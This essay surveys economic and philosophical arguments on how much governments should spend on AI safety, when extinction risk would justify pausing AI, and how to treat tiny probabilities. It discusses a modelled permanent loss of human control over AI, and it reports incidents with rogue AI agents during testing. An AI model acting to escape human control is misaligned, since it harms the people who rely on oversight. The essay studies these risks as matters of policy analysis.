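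The correction is compatible with a smaller claim that Jones (2026) also makes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that it is "easy to justify" spending a third of 1% of US GDP, or $100 billion, on safety. At the paper's value of life, a single payment of that size breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 3 in 100,000. Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.99% would bring benefits worth around $360 billion. This seems a reasonable bet at a risk of 1%, and the argument for it doesn't depend on the model, though it does require some reason to think the spending would reduce the risk.

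### How far does a dollar lower the risk?

In both calculations, the benefit is the size of the risk multiplied by the share of it that the spending removes and by the value of the lives at stake. An official who puts the risk at 1 in 100 and expects a programme to remove a thousandth of it should spend as much as one who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 and expects the programme to remove a hundredth. Officials who agree on the risk can still disagree about the budget if they expect the programme to remove different shares of it.

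Jones's estimate depends heavily on how much risk the spending can remove. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, the published figure falls from 15.8% of GDP to 5.9%. If spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, the figure is 7.2%. With the units corrected, spending in the baseline case is worthwhile only if a year's GDP would remove more than about 80% of the removable risk. In July 2025 slides, Jones listed the evidence on how well safety spending works as an open question.

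Nobody knows what $30 trillion of safety research would achieve, but no government has to decide whether to spend that much. The effect of the first few billion dollars matters far more. In Jones's formula, the first dollars are only modestly more effective than the average dollar when spending equals a whole year's GDP, which seems too pessimistic about early spending. Early money can pay for obvious work, such as testing whether models help with bioweapons, while after a trillion dollars it would be hard to find more researchers to hire. Lashkari puts total AI investment at about 1% of US GDP, so Jones's baseline implies spending around 16 times as much on making AI safe as on AI itself.

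*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Gan models a single AI company during an 18-month surge in which its systems go from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI, which need not kill everyone. The company moves computing power from customers to safety research, and it moves the most near the start, when the research can protect against more of the danger to come. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have had during the surge, or about two months' worth.

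In Gan's model, this spending cuts a 25% chance of catastrophe to 14%, and a 75% chance to 51%. The first reduction, 11 percentage points, is 44 times the quarter of a point that Jones expects from spending a whole year's GDP. Gan and Jones both assumed, without measurements, how quickly safety work lowers the risk. Gan calls the results a conditional scenario built from risk judgments. Safety research can also help make AI more capable, as Gan notes, so some of the money may speed up the arrival of the systems that people are worried about.

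Advocates can reasonably argue that spending needs to reduce the risk only a tiny amount to be justified, and that it would be strange if the first substantial spending had no effect. Sceptics can reasonably reply that multiplying an uncertain risk by an unmeasured effect gives a number that looks much more reliable than it is. Their objection is strongest against spending whole percentage points of GDP, because a mistake on that scale would be very expensive.

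### What governments pay to stop asteroids

Governments may not value protection against extinction at $10 million a life. Chevalier looks at asteroid defence, which they already pay for. Like a rogue AI, a large asteroid could kill everyone, and one country's defences protect the rest of the world. The odds of an asteroid strike are much better known than those of an AI catastrophe, at about 1 in 700,000 a year for an asteroid that might bring down civilisation.

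In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of nearby objects 140 metres or more across by 2020, but at first gave it little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft changed a harmless asteroid's path. Chevalier puts the total cost at a generous $3 billion and guesses that the programme halved the danger to the United States. Over ten years, that lowers the chance of losing the US population by 1.2 in 100,000, which saves about 4,000 lives on average. The government therefore paid about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would suggest.

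The estimate is rough. Chevalier's risk figure includes smaller asteroids that would destroy a single city, yet the calculation assumes that any hit on the United States would kill all 340 million Americans. Excluding those asteroids raises the implied value per life to about $1.2 million. But the programme should protect people for far longer than ten years, which would lower the value. Either way, the value is well below the one US regulators use for cars and factories.

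Polling doesn't fit well with the idea that people care less about extinction than the sum of individual deaths implies. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, and only 9% thought NASA should not do it. Chevalier suggests that the public finds it hard to judge tiny probabilities, and so puts little pressure on politicians to spend more. This problem should be worse for AI, since nobody can look up the odds. The asteroid budget is good evidence of governments' willingness to pay, but only weak evidence of how much they should spend.

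Other countries have even less reason to act. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States does, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing, because it gets the protection free. Chevalier expects this free riding to be harder to overcome with AI. A country that lets others fund safety research can share in the results, as it can with asteroid defence. If others also restrict their own AI companies, it can take the business they give up, a gain that asteroid defence doesn't offer.

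Because of free riding, a measure can also fail a national cost-benefit analysis even though the world as a whole ought to fund it. Shulman and Thornley count only American lives, and on their cautious figures a $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail if the United States paid for it alone. It would pass easily if many countries shared the cost.

### What do governments spend now?

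Public spending on AI safety is far below any of these totals. The UK government's AI Security Institute, one of the best-known public bodies in the field, tests the most powerful models before their release. According to DSIT (2025), the British science and technology department, the institute's budget was £66 million in 2025/26, followed by £240 million over the four years to 2029/30 (£60 million a year).

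The government raised this in October 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic models had been involved in security incidents during testing. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an additional £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the final budget included £165 million for a wider AI biosecurity programme and £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents. It is debatable how much of this counts as AI safety spending, since some of the biosecurity money pays for using AI against other dangers.

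Shulman and Thornley point to $20 million in US National Science Foundation grants for AI safety research in 2023, which is 2% of the $1 billion a year they would allow. Chevalier reported in September 2025 that Congress and the president had kept up asteroid spending, about $300 million that year, while cutting spending on AI risk. AI companies also pay for safety work. Gan notes that in 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI. Public money adds less if it funds work that companies would have done anyway.

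Shulman and Thornley's method gives a rough test of the British budget. If the extra £120 million covers the same four years, the institute gets £360 million in all, or about $480 million. Britain has about 69 million people, and Chevalier reports that European values of a statistical life are about half the American ones. With a life valued at $3.5 million and the other assumptions unchanged, the budget breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 7 in 1,000,000. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, the institute would have to remove 0.7% of it. If the risk is 1 in 1,000,000, even removing all of it would not justify the budget, and the institute would also have to prevent smaller harms, such as cyberattacks.

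## When would the risk justify slowing AI down?

Slowing AI down can cost far more than funding safety research because it delays whatever benefits AI would bring. Suppose advanced AI would raise economic growth from 2% a year to 10%. In a $30 trillion economy, about the size of the American one, a year's delay would leave income roughly $2.4 trillion lower by the end of that year, and the economy would stay a year behind for as long as the fast growth lasted. Even if AI added only half a percentage point to growth, the first year's loss would be $150 billion, compared with the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley allow for AI safety.

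Delay may also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. If AI would have prevented nearly all of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to as many expected deaths as adding 0.8 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies. That assumption is very uncertain. Bostrom expects that medical breakthroughs from systems just short of human-level AI would still have to go through clinical trials and would take time to reach most of the world.

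### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

Before working on safety spending, Jones asked when society should stop using AI altogether. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) weighs faster growth against a chance of human extinction.

In the simpler of the paper's two models, AI raises consumption by 10% each year it runs, but also has some chance each year of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running AI for another year is worthwhile if the growth exceeds the yearly risk multiplied by six. At a risk of 1% a year, the cost is 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so AI should run. At 2%, the cost is 12%, so society should shut it down at once.

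How long AI should run at the 1% annual risk depends on how fast the value of extra income falls as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and satisfaction never rises above a fixed ceiling, however large the income. With γ at 1, Jones finds it best to run AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it is best to run AI for four and a half years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a 4% chance of extinction.

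The second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk. Society either never uses advanced AI, or launches it and faces some chance that everyone dies immediately. The table gives the highest chance that Jones's planner would accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income | Infinite income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
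| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or lower, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite income. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers values above 1, as many economists do.

### A worked case

The middle row is easy to reproduce. With γ at 2 and today's consumption counted as 1, the welfare of a population is

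W = 7/(r + m) − 1/(r + m + g)

Here m is the yearly death rate, g is the growth rate, and r is the planner's discount rate minus the birth rate. Jones sets r at 1%. The 7 is the ceiling on satisfaction. Jones chooses it so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption.

1. Without AI, the death rate is 1% and growth is 2%, so W = 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325.
2. With AI and 10% growth, W = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7.
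3. Launching is worthwhile if the chance of survival multiplied by 341.7 is more than 325. The chance of extinction must therefore be below 4.9%.
4. If AI also halves the death rate, W = 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458, and the limit rises to 29%.

Growth shrinks the 25 that the planner subtracts in the first step, but even infinite income could only reduce it to zero. Longer lives raise the 350. Jones says lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both concern whether people are alive. But halving the death rate is a huge assumption, because it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

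Several estimates fall between the two limits. The median AI researcher's 10% and the AI safety leaders' 25% are both too high to accept if AI only raises incomes, but acceptable if it also doubles lifespans. (Both surveys also counted permanent disempowerment, which Jones's model leaves out.) People who agree on the risk can therefore disagree about stopping AI because they expect different medical benefits from it.

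Caring more about future generations can lower or raise the limit on acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. When Jones discounts the future less, the limit for infinite income falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, because there is more to lose. If AI halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30% to 91%, because many future people would enjoy the longer lives. Lashkari's doubt about adding up individual deaths applies here too, and anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of those deaths should set stricter limits.

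### What a year's delay has to achieve

Few people who favor slowing AI down want to abandon it permanently. The same formula can show how much a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of launching AI to be worthwhile, assuming growth and death rates don't change during the delay.

| One-time chance of extinction if launched now | Share a year must remove if AI only raises growth | Share if AI also halves the death rate |
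|---|---|---|
| 10% | Too dangerous to launch at this risk | about 5% |
| 1% | about 18% | about 64% |
| 0.1% | more than all of it | more than all of it |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | more than all of it | more than all of it |

At a 1% risk, a year's delay is plausibly justified if AI would only raise incomes, but hard to defend if it would also save lives quickly. At 0.1%, a year's delay could not be justified only by preventing extinction, even if it removed all of the risk. A month's delay would have to remove about a sixth of the risk, or more than half if AI would also halve the death rate. So a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can consistently support a $10 billion research programme and oppose a pause.

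Tom Houlden's forum post *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) summarises and extends Jones's paper. In the simpler model, Jones had assumed that all growth stops once society turns AI off. Houlden lets the economy keep growing at 2%, so less depends on AI. In a case close to Jones's 40-year run, this cuts the best length of time to run AI from 37 years to 15, which lowers the total risk of extinction from about 31% to 14%. In another case, it becomes best never to run AI at all. In the remaining cases, the change is modest.

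Houlden also tests a six-month pause before launching an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk. The pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. It raises welfare only if the value of extra income falls slowly as income grows, and either the planner discounts the future little or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future, and the losses in other cases are around 0.4%. Houlden at first found that the best length of pause was zero in most cases. In August 2025 Houlden reported a coding error in those results, and the corrected code shows that pausing is best in some further cases.

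Bostrom's 2026 paper measures years of life instead of income and counts only people already alive. Without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), they have about 40 years left on average. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, that chance would have to be below 33%.

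Waiting changes the comparison, because safety work lowers the risk while people go on dying. If the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these as the best delays:

| Risk if launched now | Best delay | Best delay with future years discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |

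Without discounting, delay is justified under Bostrom's formula only once the risk reaches about 19%. If safety work halves the risk every year, that threshold drops to about 3%, so the speed of safety progress matters as much as the size of the risk. In other versions of the model, safety progress is fastest just after human-level AI exists, when researchers can study the real system. Bostrom therefore favours "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

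The argument is internally consistent, but it depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure and on leaving out everyone not yet born. Bostrom acknowledges this omission and says the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for rushing ahead and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

### A much stricter limit

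Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion from similar economics. They consider an AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the main decisions. Growth jumps to 30% a year if the AI's goals match ours, and everyone dies at once if they don't. With γ at 1.5, which they consider realistic, and a 3% discount rate, society should accept at most a 0.28% chance of extinction. (One passage in the April 2026 version gives 0.0028%, but the table and discussion both support 0.28%.) Even the superforecasters' 0.38% exceeds that limit. The limit is 45% with γ at 1 and about 1 in 87,000 with γ at 2.

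The 0.28% depends on how Growiec and Prettner measure consumption. They express it as a multiple of the minimum that keeps a person alive, and their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's paper. At American levels of consumption, that is about $17 million per year of life. Using Jones's six and changing nothing else raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. The 0.28% is therefore weak support for a near-total ban, though their broader point that the answer is "extremely sensitive" to γ holds up well.

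They also calculate how much consumption people would give up to remove the risk if nobody could stop AI. With γ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At 30% growth, even a loss that large puts people only about seven years behind where they would have been. In a model with growth that fast, a delay of several years is a small sacrifice if it removes the risk.

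### Could going faster be safer?

Jones's second model assumes that a world without AI is perfectly safe. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that if dangerous technology already exists, slow growth has risks of its own. Suppose the weapons and laboratories of a given era carry a 0.1% yearly risk of ending civilisation. The total risk is about 5% if that era lasts 50 years, and about half that if it lasts 25. Richer societies are also willing to give up more consumption for safety, so faster growth leads them to reduce the danger sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect risk to rise and then fall as societies get richer, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". The abstract of the December 2025 version, reproduced on Marginal Revolution, describes the risk-minimising growth rate as typically positive and possibly high.

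This is a good argument against stopping technology in general, but a weaker one against slowing AI in particular, because AI may be one of the things that makes the next era dangerous. According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises a related objection to Aschenbrenner's earlier model. The model ties risk to how much people consume, but the worst risks plausibly come from technology itself. If so, getting richer would not necessarily reduce them.

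*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes the danger from existing systems from the danger added by each step to a more capable system. During a pause, only the first continues. A month's delay is worthwhile if that month's research removes more danger from future development than existing systems add during the month. This assumes that the laboratory later resumes exactly the same course of development. In practice, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the laboratory could advance faster afterwards and lose some of the safety it gained. Houlden argues that a pause with no investment in safety research is unlikely to make AI any safer.

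### One planner, many rivals

All these models assume a single planner who chooses for everyone. A comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* recounts that Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the $400 billion proposal with Thornley, criticized Aschenbrenner's original paper for this assumption. Real policy on existential risk doesn't come from one worldwide decision that balances consumption against danger.

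Even within one country, people should accept different levels of risk. In Jones's model with γ at 2, an American who consumes half the average should accept up to a 10% chance of extinction for faster growth, while one who consumes twice the average should accept only 2.4%. Bostrom adds that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that humanity can rationally accept risks of a few percent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. The executives who decide when to launch may therefore accept more risk than the public would.

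A pause is harder to justify when rivals may not join it. Suppose a year's pause would lower the risk from 1% to 0.7% if everyone waited, but there is a one in four chance that a less careful developer launches first, at a risk of 2%. The overall risk is then 0.75 × 0.7% + 0.25 × 2%, or slightly over 1%, so the pause causes delay without reducing the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the companies as stuck in a collective action problem, in which a company may fear the outcome and still see little point in stopping alone.

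High risk can weaken the pressure to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models rival states, each with a risk threshold that depends on how far ahead or behind it is. Above that threshold, pausing is the state's best choice purely out of self-interest. The paper uses 15% as its estimate of the risk. A government that puts the risk far lower may see no reason to pause, so states may have to agree on how large the risk is before they can agree to pause.

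Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this requires no new enforcement authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But the leading developers are only months apart, so this pause would be short. A longer one would need governments, and probably a treaty. Bostrom warns that such a pause could push the work into secret or military programmes or become a permanent ban.

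## Should very small probabilities of disaster be ignored?

Most of the calculations so far count only people who are alive now or soon will be. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. Some philosophers think this loss is so large that even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction is worth more than almost anything else a government could buy. On that view, it hardly matters whether the risk from AI is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000.

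### The value of the long-term future

Bostrom argued in 2003 that anyone who wants as much total wellbeing as possible should try to maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) develops the argument in more detail. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future.

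Greaves and MacAskill begin by estimating how many people are still to come. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species might, and 10 billion people live each century, there will be 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) more lives. Settling other planets or creating conscious digital minds would raise the number enormously. Even a 0.01% chance that humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected total. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate and think the true figure is higher. They keep 10¹⁴ for readers who give no weight to space settlement or digital minds.

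With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million people. For AI, "The Case for Strong Longtermism" assumes at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and supposes that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. The paper compares this with bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

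The table applies the same method to other levels of risk. It shows the expected number of lives saved per $100 if $1 billion removes 1% of the risk.

| Chance of extinction from AI | Counting only the 8 billion people alive today | Counting 10¹⁴ future lives | Counting 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 1,000 | 10 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.008 | 100 | 1 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000008 | 0.1 | 1 billion |

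If only living people count, the programme is better than bednets when the risk is 1 in 100 but worse when it is 1 in 1,000. If 10¹⁴ future lives also count, the programme is four times as good as bednets even at a risk of 1 in 1,000,000. With 10²⁴ future lives, it remains better until the risk falls below about 1 in 40 quadrillion, so even an estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 could be a billion times too high without changing the advice.

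The argument depends on the moral claims that future lives will be good on average and that the world is better if it contains more good lives. Many people reject the second. Someone who thinks extinction is bad only for the people it kills can use the first column.

### Pascal's mugging

In a 2009 dialogue, Bostrom imagined an unarmed mugger who asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a fantastic reward later. Pascal is almost certain the mugger is lying. But the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of it has a higher expected value than the wallet. Someone who goes by expected value alone has to hand the wallet over. The historical Pascal had argued that any chance of eternity in heaven outweighs every finite reward.

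In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that any probability of a good or bad outcome, however tiny, can outweigh a certainty if the stakes are large enough. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves 1,000 times as many lives on average, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let the 1,000 people die without saving anyone else.

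An advocate of AI safety could argue with a sceptic as the mugger argues with Pascal. However low the sceptic's estimate of the risk, the advocate can offset it with a higher estimate of the future's value. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

### Cut-offs and ceilings

The simplest defence against the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it more recently.

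Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that if we ignore outcomes whose probability is below some cut-off, the answer depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. "AI kills everyone" might have a probability of 1 in 1,000, but any version that specifies the company, month and weapon will be far less likely. With enough detail, every outcome falls below the cut-off, including the good ones.

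A more careful version ignores only the best and worst extremes of the range of outcomes, up to a fixed total probability. This solves the problem of description, but a tiny difference in probability can now decide whether an outcome counts at all. Suppose the cut-off is 1 in 100,000. A chance just below it of saving any number of people is then no better than a chance just above it of saving one person. The mugger can also easily get around the cut-off by offering odds of 1.1 in 100,000. At those odds the promise counts in full again, and a large enough reward outweighs any certain gain.

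A cut-off may not defeat longtermism either. According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that the far future can still matter greatly to someone who discounts small probabilities and so refuses the mugger. This depends on where the cut-off lies, and many estimates of extinction risk are well above any level that a defender of cut-offs would choose.

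Another defence is to assume that value has an upper limit, as Jones's model does for satisfaction from income when γ is 2. If the total value of good lives is limited in the same way, increasing the number of lives the mugger promises eventually adds almost nothing.

But a ceiling can lead to strange choices between ordinary gambles. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life would take someone almost to the limit. One coin toss offers those 10 billion years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. Another offers 10⁸⁰ years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. Someone who believes in the ceiling may have to prefer the first toss, just to avoid the extra second of misery.

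The ceiling also makes the value of helping people here depend on what happened far away. If distant galaxies have contained enough happy lives, total value is already near the ceiling, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would add almost nothing to it. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on badness even harder to accept, since another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there have already been many.

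### Every answer has an unwelcome consequence

Beckstead and Thomas show that these difficulties extend beyond particular theories by proving that any way of ranking gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features.

Someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that has a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. This seems well worth the small risk. The devil then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

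Each trade looked good, but together they lead to a terrible result. A timid person avoids it by refusing one of the trades, turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. A reckless person accepts them all, which is close to what other philosophers call fanaticism. The remaining option is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Each ticket can then be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

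Timidity can look like common sense. A raffle shows why it isn't:

1. Start with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. Suppose a timid person won't exchange it for a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people, however large.
2. Improve the raffle so that winning saves 10,000 people, except that one win in 100 goes wrong and saves 999. This is surely better, since a win almost always saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer.
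3. Keep repeating the change. Each time, a normal win saves ten times as many people, and a faulty one saves one fewer.
4. After 1,000 changes, a faulty win saves nobody. What remains is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, which is exactly the kind of gamble that the timid person refused.

If every change was an improvement, the refusal was a mistake.

Recklessness has equally odd results. A reckless person prefers even the smallest chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that is almost sure it can never achieve anything of infinite value. If its people were reckless, they would probably spend nearly all their resources looking for a way, instead of building an excellent but finite utopia, even as they became more certain of failure.

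Some philosophers accept fanaticism anyway. Hayden Wilkinson defended it in 2022, and a summary of Greaves and MacAskill's paper cites his work as evidence that denying fanaticism also has implausible consequences. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively agree, because they distrust human intuitions about very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas don't choose among the three options. They find all of them deeply unpalatable, and say the problem may reasonably make people more willing to give up transitivity.

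A finance ministry therefore can't settle the question by adopting the correct decision theory, because every known theory has serious faults. But the faults are worst at probabilities like 1 in 10²¹, and a government may never face such odds in a decision about AI.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) challenges the longtermist argument without rejecting expected value or the moral importance of future people. It argues that people who think humanity is in great danger should expect a short future, and therefore less benefit from preventing any one disaster.

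In the simplest model, each century of human life has the same value, v, and the same chance of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. Suppose a policy removes a fraction f of this century's risk and doesn't affect later centuries. It raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is

f × r × v/r = f × v

The starting level of risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century of human life. But a reduction of one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century if the risk starts at 0.2% per century, but only half a year if it starts at 20%.

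Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one raises the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times as much as this one, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is still worth only half as much as this century. Even a policy that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth just five-ninths of a century.

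In Thorstad's model, the size of the AI risk matters again. Suppose the total risk of extinction is 20% per century, and each century contains 10 billion lives. The $1 billion programme is worth about 0.5 lives per $100 if the AI risk is 1 in 100, 0.05 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 0.00005 if it is 1 in 1,000,000. It beats bednets easily at 1 in 100 and narrowly at 1 in 1,000, but is 500 times less cost-effective than bednets at 1 in 1,000,000.

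One reply is that the danger may be temporary, and Thorstad agrees that this would change the answer. If the 20% risk lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth only three. Thorstad compares this with facing a 20% daily chance of death. Someone who faces it for a weekend should spend heavily on staying alive, while someone who faces it for a year will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

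Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly, because new technology created most of it and later technology will be more powerful. Greater international unity could help, but several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. A single world government would therefore have a stake in survival at most about 20 times larger than each of their governments has now, which is far too little to support the argument. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example if one well-meaning system had enough control to prevent other disasters.

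A forum post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, argues that superintelligence is a danger humanity may have to survive only once, unlike nuclear war, which can happen in any year. The post gives a 5% or 10% chance that something, perhaps a benign AI, will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that it was just a subjective judgement.

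Even a small chance of lasting safety greatly increases the value of reducing risk now. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger falls to 0.01% after two centuries, and a 99% chance that it stays at 20% forever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as in the simple model. In a reply to a reader, Thorstad concedes that on many assumptions even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting safety would make the value astronomical again. But Thorstad thinks several smaller objections can each cut the estimate by a factor of ten or more, so critics don't need a single decisive one.

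Thorstad's argument doesn't refute longtermism, but it shows how much depends on the chance of lasting safety. Someone who puts that chance at 5% doesn't have to appeal to tiny probabilities, but basing policy on the value of a vast future when the chance is thought to be one in a million raises the same problem as Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff determines what to do.

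### Is the risk from AI that small?

People routinely take precautions against one-in-a-million dangers. Greaves and MacAskill point out that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about that risk of death. Few people think it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt on such a trip. Pilots practise for engine failures that most of them will never experience.

By this standard, none of the three estimates of AI risk is too small to consider. A risk of 1 in 100 is 10,000 times larger than the cyclist's, and a risk of 1 in 1,000 is 1,000 times larger. Even a sceptic's estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 over ten years matches the risk at which people wear helmets. Anyone who calls AI safety a Pascal's mugging because the risk is "only" 1 in 1,000 is misjudging how large that risk is.

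But a government also needs to know the chance that its policy will prevent the disaster, which is much smaller than the chance of the disaster. If a policy removes 1% of the risk, its chance of preventing a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 when the risk is 1 in 100, and 1 in 100,000 when the risk is 1 in 1,000. When the risk is 1 in 1 million, that chance is 1 in 100 million, well below the everyday examples.

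Governments have sometimes paid for protection against very unlikely disasters. NASA's Spaceguard Survey had spent $71 million by 2012 on tracking large asteroids. The remaining chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide will hit Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million, and Greaves and MacAskill report that finding any still undetected would cost up to $1.2 billion more. Astronomers can calculate the odds of an impact from observations, but nobody can calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe that way.

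The effect of a probability cut-off also depends on what counts as one policy. If a $10 billion programme lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, a $10,000 share of it lowers the risk by 1 in 100 billion. An official who applied a one-in-a-million cut-off to each of 1,000 small grants might reject them all, even if together they would lower the risk by 1 in 10,000. Similarly, looking both ways before crossing a road is a sensible habit, even though doing it once will almost never save someone's life. If a government uses a cut-off at all, it should apply it to the whole programme.

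A policy can pass this test and still not be worthwhile. People wear helmets against a one-in-a-million risk partly because helmets are cheap, and few would give up a year's income for the same protection. If the risk from AI is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, governments can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend. If it is 1 in 1,000,000, small precautions may still be worthwhile, but the case for spending billions to prevent extinction depends almost entirely on the value of the far future.

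### What would voters accept?

Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend far more on preventing catastrophes, but they think democratic governments should not base their policy on the far future. They object that doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk.

Counting future lives can make even a tiny reduction in extinction risk enough to justify delaying AI. If a year's delay led to 62 million deaths, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. With 10¹⁴ future lives counted, a reduction of about 6 in 10 million would be enough.

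Shulman and Thornley describe what a government might do if it took such numbers seriously. It could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technology that carries even a very small risk. It could build underground colonies, permanently cut off from the rest of the world, whose residents could rebuild civilisation after a disaster. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley expect any government that tried this to lose the support of most of its citizens. There are moral objections to imposing such a policy on people who don't want it, and in practice it wouldn't last.

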